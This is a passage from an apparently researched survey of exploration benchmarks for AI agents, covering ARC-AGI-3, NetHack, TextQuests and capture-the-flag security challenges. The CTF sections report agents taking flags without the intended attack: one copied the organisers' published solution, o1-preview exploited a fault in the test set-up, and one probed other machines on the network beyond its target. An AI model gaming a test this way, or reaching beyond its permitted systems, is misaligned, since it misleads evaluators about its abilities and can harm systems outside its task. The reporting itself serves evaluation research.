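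*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that a preview competition in 2025 ranked entrants by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, so extra actions carried little penalty. Each game allowed up to 96,000 steps. The top two entries searched as much of the action space as they could to find a winning combination by chance. Under the present formula, completing a level in 4,000 actions against a baseline of 40 would score 0.0001, but the agent would be stopped after 200 actions.

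The first version of the efficiency score was also harsher because it used the second-best person as the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unlucky early choice could then dominate a player's score. Switching to the median person made the score depend less on whether the first thing a player tried happened to be right.

The cap of 1.15 also limits how much an exploit can raise the score. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of an agent that finds a two-action exploit on a level where people need 20 actions. Without the cap, that level would dominate the game's score. The capped score is the same as that of a player slightly faster than the baseline, so anyone looking for exploits has to read the trajectory.

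### Scores from March to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3 has three sets of games. Anyone can download the 25 public games. The Foundation uses 55 semi-private games for its official scores, and this testing exposes the games to the companies whose models are scored. It reserves another 55 games, which are fully private, for its competition. The public games are easier than the others and deliberately different from them, so the official leaderboard excludes scores from the public games.

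The official scores also come from two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. The table shows scores for the semi-private games.

| Model | Month tested (2026) | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
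| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but the scores it lists for the OpenAI models are the adapted ones.

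The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed histories, the model scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted settings of this kind because they are available to every customer and OpenAI did not develop them for the benchmark.

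A score of 62.7% is hard to interpret by itself because an agent could get it either by completing every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing the rest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, presumably with the adapted harness. The model represented each game as a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state.

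The competition used the fully private games, and its winning entries can run offline. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal. Competitors build their systems specifically for these games, so this score is not comparable with those of general-purpose models.

### A complete log that the agent can search

Fox and colleagues at Duke University studied what happens when an agent can look up everything it has done. They started with an ordinary coding agent, a language model that can read and write files and run programs. It received the current board at every turn and could save its own notes. Their modified version, PRO-LONG, adds one file, to which the harness appends every action, the resulting board, the level, the score and a summary of the agent's plan.

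An agent that takes its own notes has to decide what will matter, and it may leave out a detail that turns out to be important 200 actions later. A complete log keeps every detail but is too long to read. In g50t, the log grew to more than 320,000 lines. The agent therefore searches the log with text-search commands or Python programs that it writes.

In one game, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator of the rules as it understood them and ran all its logged actions through the simulator. Where the predicted boards differed from the recorded ones, it revised a rule. This let it test new ideas against the log without taking more actions, each of which would have lowered its score.

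Fox and colleagues ran both versions on the 25 public games with a limit of 500 actions per game. The log raised the average score (pass@1) by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the model. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. They then gave GPT-5.5 the log but restricted its tools.

| Tools available with the log | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
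| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All tools, including writing and editing files | 41.2% |

An agent that had the log but could only read files did about as well as one that had every tool but no log. The log and the ability to program each helped little without the other. Letting agents write and edit files, which is how they usually keep notes, added only 2.9 points. When Fox and colleagues erased the agents' own files after every turn, the agent with the log lost half a point and the one without it lost about four.

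They also had the harness condense the model's input at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000. The agent without a log got steadily worse, while the agent with one scored 44.3%, slightly above its usual result but within the margin of error. For this task, being able to look up old observations mattered more than keeping them in the input.

The benefit of the log varied by game. In sb26 and cd82, the current board shows most of what the agent needs, and both versions did well. In m0r0, where the agent moves two blocks through a maze, the version with the log scored 100% in all five runs and the version without it averaged 34.2%. With the log, the agent wrote its own model of the maze and used it to search for routes, some longer than 50 actions. Antithesis's system won NetHack by a similar search, but it could return to saved states of the real game, while the m0r0 agent searched a model it had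 built from its observations.

Results also varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.5 with the log averaged 41.2%, but taking the best of five runs for each game (best@5) gave 60.1%. The runs shared no information, so the agent found in some runs what it missed in others, perhaps because of what it happened to try first. Best@5 overstates how well the agent explores, because it doesn't count the actions in the four discarded runs. If an agent needs five attempts of 40 actions each to complete a level with a baseline of 40, best@5 gives it a score of 1, while counting all 200 actions would give it 0.04.

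Other harnesses for these games impose more structure. WorldModeler uses a prompt of about 600 lines that instructs the agent to write and update a simulator in Python, and it scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5. Arcgentica divides the work among a coordinating agent and four others, which explore, form theories, test them and solve levels. It scored 39.0% with Opus 4.6, against 42.4% for PRO-LONG. *Schema* (2026) has the agent write a program that predicts the next board, check it against past observations and search it for a plan. Taking the better of two runs, it reached 84.4% within 500 actions, compared with 82.1% for PRO-LONG with Fable 5. PRO-LONG, whose prompt is about 30 lines long, used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than the strongest rival on the same type of agent. Capable models seem to write and search simulators without being told to, provided they have the evidence to build them.

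Fable 5 with the log averaged 94.6% when allowed 2,000 actions per game instead of 500. The action budget therefore affects scores here, as it did in NetHack, even though slow solutions earn little credit.

### Five lives in NetHack

Fox and colleagues also gave agents five consecutive games of NetHack, which they call a lifetime, and scored them with BALROG's progress metric. All five games started from the same seed, so knowledge such as where the first staircase is or what a blue potion does should carry over. One version of the agent had a log of all its earlier games, while the other could save notes but had no log.

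The log made only a modest difference in the first game. After five games with GPT-5.6, the best score per lifetime averaged 24.5% across ten lifetimes with the log and 13.5% across ten without it. With the open-weight model Kimi K3, the averages were 11.3% and 5.1%. Both versions had five attempts, so luck in repeated attempts does not explain the difference. Several lifetimes with the log scored below 5% in the first one or two games and later reached between 20% and 40%.

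These results show learning from earlier failures, which the usual one-game test can't measure. An early death can still be useful if the agent learns what killed it. But repeating a seed also removes part of what makes NetHack hard, so the best lifetime's score of 40.8% isn't comparable with a score from a single game in a new dungeon. It is also well short of Astra's win.

### Failing to explore or failing to remember

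Forgetting can look like poor exploration. An agent that forgets that clicking a red block does nothing may click it again and learn nothing new. Because the score squares the ratio of actions, an agent that doubles its actions by repeating every experiment once loses three quarters of its score, even if it completes every level.

Comparing harnesses gives a rough idea of how much of the shortfall comes from memory. Without the log, GPT-5.5 was 76 points short of a full score, and adding the log recovered 17 of them, or less than a quarter. Retained reasoning recovered about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall, if OpenAI used comparable games. For GPT-6 Astra at the same "high" reasoning setting, the adapted harness recovered almost the entire shortfall, raising the score from 54.8% to 99.9%. Poor memory, rather than poor exploration, seems to explain more of the shortfall in stronger models.

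The comparison is crude, because the games and harnesses differ. The agent without a log also had notes and Python, so the first figure understates the effect of memory. Preserved reasoning also includes the model's theories and its plans for testing them, as well as a record of events. Even so, preserving earlier work evidently mattered more than thinking longer about each move. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted harness and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

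Memory limits do not fully explain the models' poor results. The models in Schmied and colleagues' button experiment stopped exploring early, although a record of all their presses would easily fit in their input. GPT-5.5 also scored 40 points below the maximum, even with a complete log and counting the best of five runs.

Perception may explain some of the remainder. *DiG-bench* (2026) reproduced the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as it could in short strings of text, and did not find the step-count advantage that people have on the original games. But perception cannot be the whole explanation either. An earlier harness from the Duke group raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 without changing the model, but left it at 0% on bp35.

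Trajectories could separate these causes better than scores do. An agent that repeats an experiment whose result is already in its history has probably forgotten the result, while one that never tries an available action has failed to explore. ARC Prize has published replays of many runs with the models' reasoning, so researchers could count both kinds of failure.

### Whether the models had seen the games

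A model that has learned the public games in training can score well on them without exploring. The Foundation showed that a high public score can mean little by releasing a program that gets 100% on all 25 games by replaying human solutions. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that two of the models they tested were released after the games and may have benefited from this.

Prior exposure to the games is unlikely to explain why the log helped. Opus 4.6 was in the Foundation's launch results, before most of the games were public, and the log improved its score about as much as it improved those of newer models. A model that remembered the solutions would also have gained little from a record of its own experiments. Prior exposure may have raised the absolute scores, however, especially the 94.6% that Fable 5 reached on public games.

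Secret games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but a developer can still train it on many similar games. The Foundation believes developers did this, deliberately or not, with the puzzles in its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' correct colour numbering, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark.

Opus 5's July score, nearly four times the previous record, raised the same suspicion. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a narrower gain on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 was statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined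 rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the same kind, although the Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used.

If a model can name a game's rules before it acts, its low action count is weak evidence of how well it explores. The same may be true of some of the near-perfect scores from the autumn, because switches that hold doors open are common in puzzle games. Testing Astra and its successors on games whose mechanics nobody had used before would provide better evidence, but the Foundation's secret games meet that condition only to the extent that their designers avoided familiar ideas.

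## TextQuests: text adventures with and without a hint book

A text adventure is a computer game that describes a scene in words and has the player type commands, such as "go north" or "open trapdoor". Infocom, the leading publisher of these games in the 1980s, also sold hint booklets for players who got stuck. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) had language models play 25 Infocom games twice, once with the booklet and once without. The difference between the two scores estimates how much worse an agent scores when it has to find things out for itself.

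The games in TextQuests are about forty years old and anyone can look up the solutions, so it can't deal with prior knowledge by keeping games secret, as ARC-AGI-3 does with most of its games. This makes the comparison between results with and without the hint book harder to interpret, but it is still one of the few direct attempts to measure how much worse agents do when they have to discover solutions themselves.

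### What the player has to find out

A text adventure does not list the available actions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, interviewed for IBM's *Classic text games are the new frontier for AI benchmarking*, estimates that a player could type quadrillions of different phrases. The larger games have hundreds of connected rooms and no on-screen map, so players in the 1980s drew their own.

The puzzles come in chains, and an object may be useful only far from where the player finds it. In Wishbringer, for example, the player can wish for rain only while holding an umbrella. A player who leaves the umbrella behind because it seems useless discovers the mistake much later, if at all.

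Some mistakes in a text adventure make the game unwinnable without ending it or alerting the player, who can then spend hours looking for a solution that no longer exists. In NetHack, by contrast, a fatal mistake ends the game.

By its own account, *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023) was the first paper to assess large language models using text games. TextQuests is much larger, and Phan and colleagues designed it to test the model with as little help from the harness as possible.

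### How TextQuests runs and scores a game

At each turn, the agent receives the game's latest text and the complete history of the run, and replies with a short explanation and one command. The harness keeps these explanations but discards any longer reasoning. It provides no notepad, map or search program. Phan and colleagues left out such aids because earlier demonstrations of models playing Pokémon had relied on them, which made it hard to tell what the model itself contributed. They also chose text games so that errors in visual perception would not be mistaken for errors in reasoning.

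A run stops after 500 commands or when the agent finishes the game. People can spend more than 30 hours on one of these games. A solution takes hundreds of precise commands, so the limit leaves only modest room for wandering.

TextQuests measures progress by checkpoints, which mark the puzzles and events that a player must get through to finish a game. An agent that passes 6 of a game's 20 checkpoints has made 30% progress, and the benchmark score is the average progress over the 25 games. Phan and colleagues did not use the games' own points because those often reward side exploration and cleverness. A player can finish Moonmist or The Witness without earning all the points. The prompt doesn't mention the checkpoints, so the partial credit helps researchers compare agents but doesn't make the reward less sparse for the agent.

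The harness also saves the game after every command, and the agent can return to any earlier step by typing "restore" and the step's number. This imitates how people played, saving before anything risky. The agent can also explore from an earlier step without replaying the game to get there, as Go-Explore did with its saved states, since the record of what it tried stays in its input. The feature raised progress by more than 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and by 6 for the weaker Grok 3 mini. To escape an unwinnable position, though, an agent has to suspect it is in one and work out which command caused it.

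### Opening the dam in Zork I

One puzzle in Zork I starts at a dam, where the player finds a control panel with a large bolt and a green plastic bubble. The shortest solution from there takes seven commands.

| Command | What the player sees | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2. Go north twice | A maintenance room with a wrench and four coloured buttons | None |
| 3. Take the wrench | The wrench is now in the inventory | None |
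| 4. Push the yellow button | A click | None |
| 5–6. Go south twice | The green bubble on the panel is glowing | None |
| 7. Turn the bolt with the wrench | The gates open and the reservoir behind the dam begins to drain | A checkpoint, if one marks this puzzle |
| Some turns later: pick up the jewels on the reservoir floor | A trunk of treasure | Zork's own points |

The player earns nothing for the first six commands. The fourth is the easiest to get wrong, because the bubble it lights is two rooms away. A player who pushes the button, hears a click and leaves has activated the panel without knowing it.

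The blue button bursts a pipe. If the player leaves without plugging the leak, the room fills with water and becomes inaccessible. A player who left the wrench inside can never open the dam and so can no longer win, but may not realise this for another hundred commands.

According to the booklet, the bolt turns with the wrench, and the buttons in the maintenance room activate the panel. The hints about the panel don't specify which button to press, and an agent with the booklet still has to type the same seven commands. But it no longer has to discover that a bolt in one place depends on a button in another.

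### Results with and without the booklet

The table shows some of the 22 models that Phan and colleagues tested. The last column gives the number of games each model finished with the hint book. No model finished a game without it.

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Difference (points) | Games finished with hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 32.2 | 5 |
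| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 34.1 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.2 | 3 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 29.5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 14.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 8.6 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 1.1 | 0 |

(The paper's summary table gives GPT-5 71.2% with hints, while its two more detailed tables give 70.0%.)

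Without the booklet, GPT-5 was 62 points short of a full score, and it gained 32 of them with the booklet. The five strongest models in the table gained between 43% and 52% of their missing points this way. So not knowing what to do accounts for roughly half of the points these models missed, and they still missed the rest when the booklet more or less gave them the solution.

A small difference between a model's scores with and without the hint booklet does not show that it explores well. Haiku 3.5 gained almost nothing from the booklet, most likely because it could not use the hints. The difference is informative only for models that can follow hints, and mainly when comparing models that follow them equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored about the same with hints, but o3 scored almost 8 points higher without them. Either o3 was better at finding things out or it remembered more about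 the games. Luck could also explain part of the gap, since each model played only one run in each condition.

These models are from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. By late 2025 the Center for AI Safety, where Phan works, had included text adventures in the capability ranking on its AI Dashboard. Gemini 3 Pro led the text ranking at the time, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, but that ranking averages five tests.

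More recently, University of Twente researchers had chatbots play a single game, Zork, 40 times. ZDNet Korea's *AI도 못 깨는 게임이 있다…챗GPT·클로드·제미나이, 1970년대 텍스트 게임 줄줄이 실패* reports that the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, got about 75 of 350 points. This score uses the game's own points, so it can't be placed on the TextQuests scale. Neither result is much evidence of how a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra would perform.

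### Why the difference is a rough estimate

The booklet supplies facts and also saves commands, since an agent that doesn't have to search for the wrench has more of its 500 commands left for later puzzles. Phan and colleagues' longer runs suggest that the saved commands matter little. With 800 commands and no hints, GPT-5 reached 41.2%, 29 points below its score with hints after 500 commands.

A larger problem is that the hints replace some of the agent's reasoning as well as its exploration. A player can find a bolt, a wrench and a row of buttons by exploring, but must still work out how they fit together. The booklet supplies both the facts and the inference, so the difference in performance with and without it overstates the effect of having to explore alone. The booklet also includes warnings about mistakes that exploring at that moment would not have revealed, such as the advice in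 the Wishbringer hints to hold on to the umbrella.

General advice seems to help agents much less than specific information, such as being told about a particular bolt. In the Twente experiment, chatbots given detailed instructions on movement, combat, the goal and the main strategies scored no better than those given a minimal prompt, though the models and scoring differed from those of TextQuests.

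Training data probably pushes the estimate the other way. Riedl told IBM that Zork is almost certainly in most models' training sets, and that larger models are more likely to have memorised it. He suggested that smaller models may therefore be a better guide to how AI copes with something new. If a model remembers part of a walkthrough, it already has some hints in the no-hint condition, and the booklet adds less. The games writer Cara Ellison went further, arguing that such tests measure only whether a model has seen the language before. That seems too strong, since a model that could recall whole walkthroughs should have finished at least one game without hints. Partial recall is harder to rule out, and Phan and colleagues did not measure it.

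A new game avoids most of this problem. In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, the blogger derekjames describes a home-made dungeon with ten rooms. The player has to find a handle, fit it to a crank in another room, and turn the crank to rotate a third room until its two openings line up with the neighbouring doorways. Agents were still doing badly at it months after the first attempts. The first success came later, with Claude Opus 5 in a custom harness, according to *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*. Agents could therefore fail at a ten-room game when they had no old walkthrough to remember, even while other agents were doing well on far larger tasks. One small game can't show how much remembered walkthroughs contribute to the Infocom scores.

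### Getting lost with the whole record at hand

In the ARC-AGI-3 experiments, agents did better once they could search a complete log. A TextQuests agent has no tools for searching its history, but its input includes every observation and command since the start of the game. The models still lost track of what had happened. In Zork I, they believed they had dropped a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room, and that they had picked up objects they had never taken.

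Models also got lost. In Wishbringer, the player climbs a cliff and later has to come back down, which only requires reversing the directions of the climb. Most models couldn't do this, even though the directions were in their input. Some used one of the game's magic wishes to get down instead. Josh Spurgin, an IBM specialist, interpreted this as caution without understanding, but using a wish is also reasonable for an agent that can't reconstruct the path.

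As the record grew, often past 100,000 tokens, the models increasingly repeated earlier actions instead of forming new plans. ChatGPT 5.2 did the same in the Twente experiment, returning several times to open a mailbox it had already emptied. This repetition may be why the extra 300 commands in Phan and colleagues' longer runs added so little.

All the leading models struggled with mazes, according to Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025). Many rooms in Zork's maze have identical descriptions, so players traditionally drop a different object in each to tell them apart. Opus 4.5 tried this in the Twente experiment, but it made the mistake of dropping its lantern and later ended up in the dark without it. Dropping an object was still good exploration, even for a chatbot that has a transcript of its moves, because a list of moves through identical rooms does not show whether a room is new. ZDNet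 Korea is therefore mistaken in treating the practice as pointless for such a chatbot.

Longer reasoning before each command generally went with more progress in TextQuests, but only up to a point, since much of the game is simple movement that needs little thought. A limit on commands does not restrict reasoning, whereas Entropic Thoughts' *Updated LLM Benchmark (Gemini 3 Flash)* gave each model a fixed budget of $0.15 for its text adventures, so a model that reasons at length before every move sees fewer rooms. The Twente researchers found no benefit from the chatbots' extended thinking modes, so the value of extra reasoning may depend on the model or the set-up.

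### Harmful actions

TextQuests also measures the harm an agent does to others during a game. An earlier project by Hendrycks and colleagues labelled actions in these games by how harmful they are, and the harm score is the sum of the labels for all the agent's actions. The labels cover any harmful action, however minor, even if the player has a good reason for it. Since the total grows with the length of a run, Phan and colleagues recommend dividing it by the number of steps when runs differ in length.

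Agents that make similar progress can have different harm scores. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 both reached about 31% progress, but Grok 4's average harm score was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest harm score (7.4), but it also made the least progress (4.8%), so it may have had few opportunities to do harm.

Between 500 and 800 commands, Gemini 2.5 Pro's progress without hints rose by only 2 points, while its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. If the 800-command run continued the 500-command run, its harm per command was about two and a half times as high in the last 300 commands as in the first 500. GPT-5's rate barely changed. An agent that has run out of ideas may start attacking or breaking things to see what happens, but confirming this would require checking the trajectories.

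The Center for AI Safety also uses the harm score as one of six tests in its ranking of models by risk, so the same 25 games are used to measure both a model's capability and its safety. Trying everything is a reasonable way to explore a game that has a restore command, and the harm score checks whether an agent sets itself any limits while doing so.

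## Capture-the-flag challenges with credit for partial progress

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the player must find a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable computer system. People use these challenges in competitions and to teach security, and researchers now give them to language model agents.

The agent usually works from a machine with security tools installed and reaches the target over a private network. It gets the target's address, a short description and sometimes a few of the target's files. It then chooses its own commands, and the grader checks whether it found the flag.

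Agents spend most of their steps in these challenges exploring. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) classified the steps in 1,435 attempts by six models. The agents gathered information about the target in about half the steps (52%) and looked for weaknesses in it in another 19%. They carried out an attack in only 15%.

### One string at the end of a chain

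Imagine a challenge in which a library has put its catalogue on a website and the flag is in a file that only the administrator can open. The agent has to get through five stages:

1. Find a page that the site does not link to.
2. Find a password on that page.
3. Work out whose password it is and log in.
4. Find the mistake that lets this user act as administrator.
5. Find the file that holds the flag and submit the flag.

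The first four stages carry no points, so an agent that becomes administrator and then searches the wrong folders scores 0, the same as an agent that looks at the front page and gives up.

Pass-or-fail scoring also hides improvement. An agent with a 20% chance of getting through each of five stages captures the flag in about 0.03% of attempts. Doubling its chance at each stage to 40% raises that to only 1%, so ten attempts would probably not show the improvement. Doubling it again to 80% raises the success rate to 33%, which looks like a sudden leap.

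### Cybench: solving times and subtasks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions and records how long the fastest human team took to solve each. These first-solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, so researchers can describe an agent by the longest first-solve time among the challenges it solves. None of the eight models tested solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. However, each agent had only 15 steps and saw only its last three exchanges with the machine.

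They also split the challenges into subtasks, which are questions with short answers. The harness presents the questions in order and allows the agent five steps and one answer for each. The answer to the last question is always the flag, so the same agent can try to find the flag with and without the earlier questions.

| Model | Flag captured without subtasks | Flag captured with subtasks | Share of subtasks solved |
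| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview captured the same number of flags, but o1-preview solved more of the subtasks.

Cybench no longer separates the strongest models. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 challenges tested in each of ten trials, and said the benchmark was no longer informative enough about frontier models. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a small security model, found the same problem when it scored whole challenges, because the strongest models solved more than 80% of the 33 challenges. It therefore went back to scoring the 171 subtasks individually.

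### Ten machines with hidden checkpoints

Another way to give partial credit is to let the agent run without intervention and examine its trajectory afterwards. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to compare the agent's log with a list of milestones. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) extended this method and measured how well such a grader agrees with people.

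The benchmark uses ten challenges of low to moderate difficulty, each a complete virtual machine with a published solution. Each challenge has a list of checkpoints drawn from its solution, such as recovering a password or gaining administrator rights. A checkpoint counts however the agent reaches it, and the score is the share of checkpoints passed. As in TextQuests, the agent never sees the list, so the reward stays sparse.

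Ten models each attempted every challenge three times, with at most 60 steps per run. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max passed 35% of the checkpoints on average. MiniMax-M1, Devstral 2512, MiMo-V2 Flash and Palmyra X5 came next with 20% to 22%, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash with 16%. Nova-2 Lite, Grok Code Fast 1 and Qwen3-Next 80B scored 12% or 13%, and Nemotron-3 Nano came last with 5%. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten machines, so every model in those tests would have scored zero if only the final flag counted.

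The agents did best on machines that follow a common pattern, in which the agent gets in through a weakness in a website and then gains more privileges. They did worst where they had to search broadly and make sense of something unusual. They averaged 10% on the hardest machine, which requires searching for hidden directories, and 25% on the easiest. These results are roughly what one would expect if the models relied more on familiar routines than on exploration, although the machines also differ in other ways.

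Most progress came in the first 20 steps, after which the agents tended to get lost. Some gave up early: Grok Code Fast 1 used an average of 23 of its 60 steps. Others kept repeating commands that had already failed, or started over. Agents also redid work because they rarely saved intermediate results, although files on the machine they worked from persisted throughout the run. Astra, by contrast, kept its notes in files during its NetHack win.

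The repeated commands are stronger evidence of poor persistence than the early progress is. Checkpoints follow the order of the solution, and the early ones are mostly easier, so even an agent that never gave up would reach more of them early in a run than late.

The finding is also out of date for the strongest models. The study excluded models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, and the best model it tested was GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Around the time of that model's release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular were testing what longer runs add. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that older models soon stopped improving when given more budget, but models from November 2025 onwards could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were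 solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A limit of 60 steps would miss such late successes, whereas Irregular allowed 1,000. By December 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models were solving its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The strongest models would probably score well above the 35% ceiling on the ten machines, but a rerun would be needed to confirm this.

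### How far to trust the checkpoints

In this study, one language model summarizes the trajectory, which can be very long, and another compares the summary with the hidden checkpoints. The grade therefore depends on the summary keeping the relevant evidence. Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.78, and the best pair of models reached 0.72 against the humans. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement fell below zero whichever model judged them.

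They also assume that the published solution is the only one. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found no second route on their ten machines, but OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) notes that most of the CTF solutions by o1-preview and o1-mini were shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. In the library challenge, an agent that reached the administrator's account without the password would miss two or three checkpoints and score below an agent that followed the expected route and failed at the end.

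### What announced subtasks give away

Cybench's subtasks don't need a judge because each has a fixed answer. But a question can reveal what the agent was supposed to discover. In one Cybench challenge, an early question asks which file contains a certain flaw, and the next question names the file. GPT-4o got the early question wrong and answered all the others correctly, including the one about the flag.

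The library challenge would include questions such as "Which page does the site not link to?" and "Which user does the password belong to?" An agent that would never have suspected a hidden page learns from the first question that there is one. The table shows how three agents might score.

| Agent | Flag only | Hidden checkpoints | Announced subtasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up at the front page unless told what to look for; cannot find the flag's file | 0% | 0% | 80% |
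| Becomes administrator unaided; cannot find the flag's file | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Has an even chance at each stage it reaches (average of many runs) | 3% | 19% | 50% |

Only hidden checkpoints separate the agent that explored from the agent that followed directions. The third agent gains from announced subtasks even if the questions contain no useful information, because a failure at one stage no longer keeps it from trying the next. Its 50% measures skill at single stages, while its 3% measures whether it can link them together. (The calculation assumes that each question lets the agent start that stage afresh.)

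The questions helped the 2024 models only slightly. Across the eight models in Cybench, the average share of flags captured rose from 9.7% without subtasks to 10.9% with them. These agents mostly failed even when they knew what to look for. Similarly, Claude Haiku 3.5 gained almost nothing from the hint book in TextQuests. On the hardest Cybench challenge, no model succeeded even after a question had pointed to the right method. The comparison is rough because each model had one attempt per challenge and the number of steps with subtasks depended on the number of questions.

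Guidance made a much larger difference in AutoPenBench, where an agent working alone solved 21% of 33 tasks and one that could get human assistance solved 64%. On the 11 tasks built around real, publicly known flaws, the success rate rose from 9% to 73%. A person can also correct the agent's mistakes, so these gains overstate how much it would benefit from just knowing where to look.

Better evidence comes from outside security. *Memphis* (2026) is a simulation in which an agent has to get lamps made. In one set of runs, the agent received a hint containing much of what an earlier agent had found out for itself, such as where to buy the parts and who could wire them. The hint raised the average from 1.0 lamp to 9.2. If an agent can use information, giving it that information can raise its score far more than the skill the test was meant to measure, so a score on announced subtasks is a poor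 guide to exploration.

### Flags captured without the attack

Flag-only scoring can also give too much credit. Milner and colleagues checked how agents had obtained 1,056 correct flags on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. They found that 72.9% of the flags came from an attack on the target and another 10.9% from reasoning that human reviewers accepted. They found neither for the remaining 16.2%. Counting only flags backed by an attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%.

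Most of the unsupported flags were exposed, so the agent came across them without attacking anything. This happened in 151 cases, while the agent remembered the flag or looked it up in 17. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target because the network connection kept failing, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from there.

The problem was worst on Cybench, where 31% of the captured flags had no support. One challenge had taken the fastest human team almost 25 hours. All six models captured its flag without carrying out the intended attack, because the set-up exposed the flag. A long human solving time is weak evidence of an agent's horizon if the agent can skip the work.

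These are exploits, but most brought an immediate reward. Runs with unsupported flags also got less far through the usual sequence of an attack, partly because of how Milner and colleagues defined these runs. The audit is therefore evidence that agents take flags they come across, but it provides little evidence about whether they would work towards an exploit with a delayed reward.

OpenAI's o1 system card describes a 2024 challenge whose target had failed to start. After some investigation, o1-preview obtained the flag through a fault in the test set-up instead. In a related accident, Al-Kaswan and colleagues shut down a target during a run, and the agent probed other systems on the local network until they stopped it. An agent that explores persistently may also probe systems outside the challenge, particularly when the intended route is unavailable.

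### AISI's shorter cyber tasks

The closest thing to a current standard is AISI's set of 96 "narrow" tasks, each testing a particular skill on a self-contained system. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons over time, with five attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts these 70 by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone technical with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten.

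AISI reports the average success rate at each difficulty level, so a weak agent can score on the easy tasks without checkpoints. But an agent that fails an expert task at the last step gets no credit for it.

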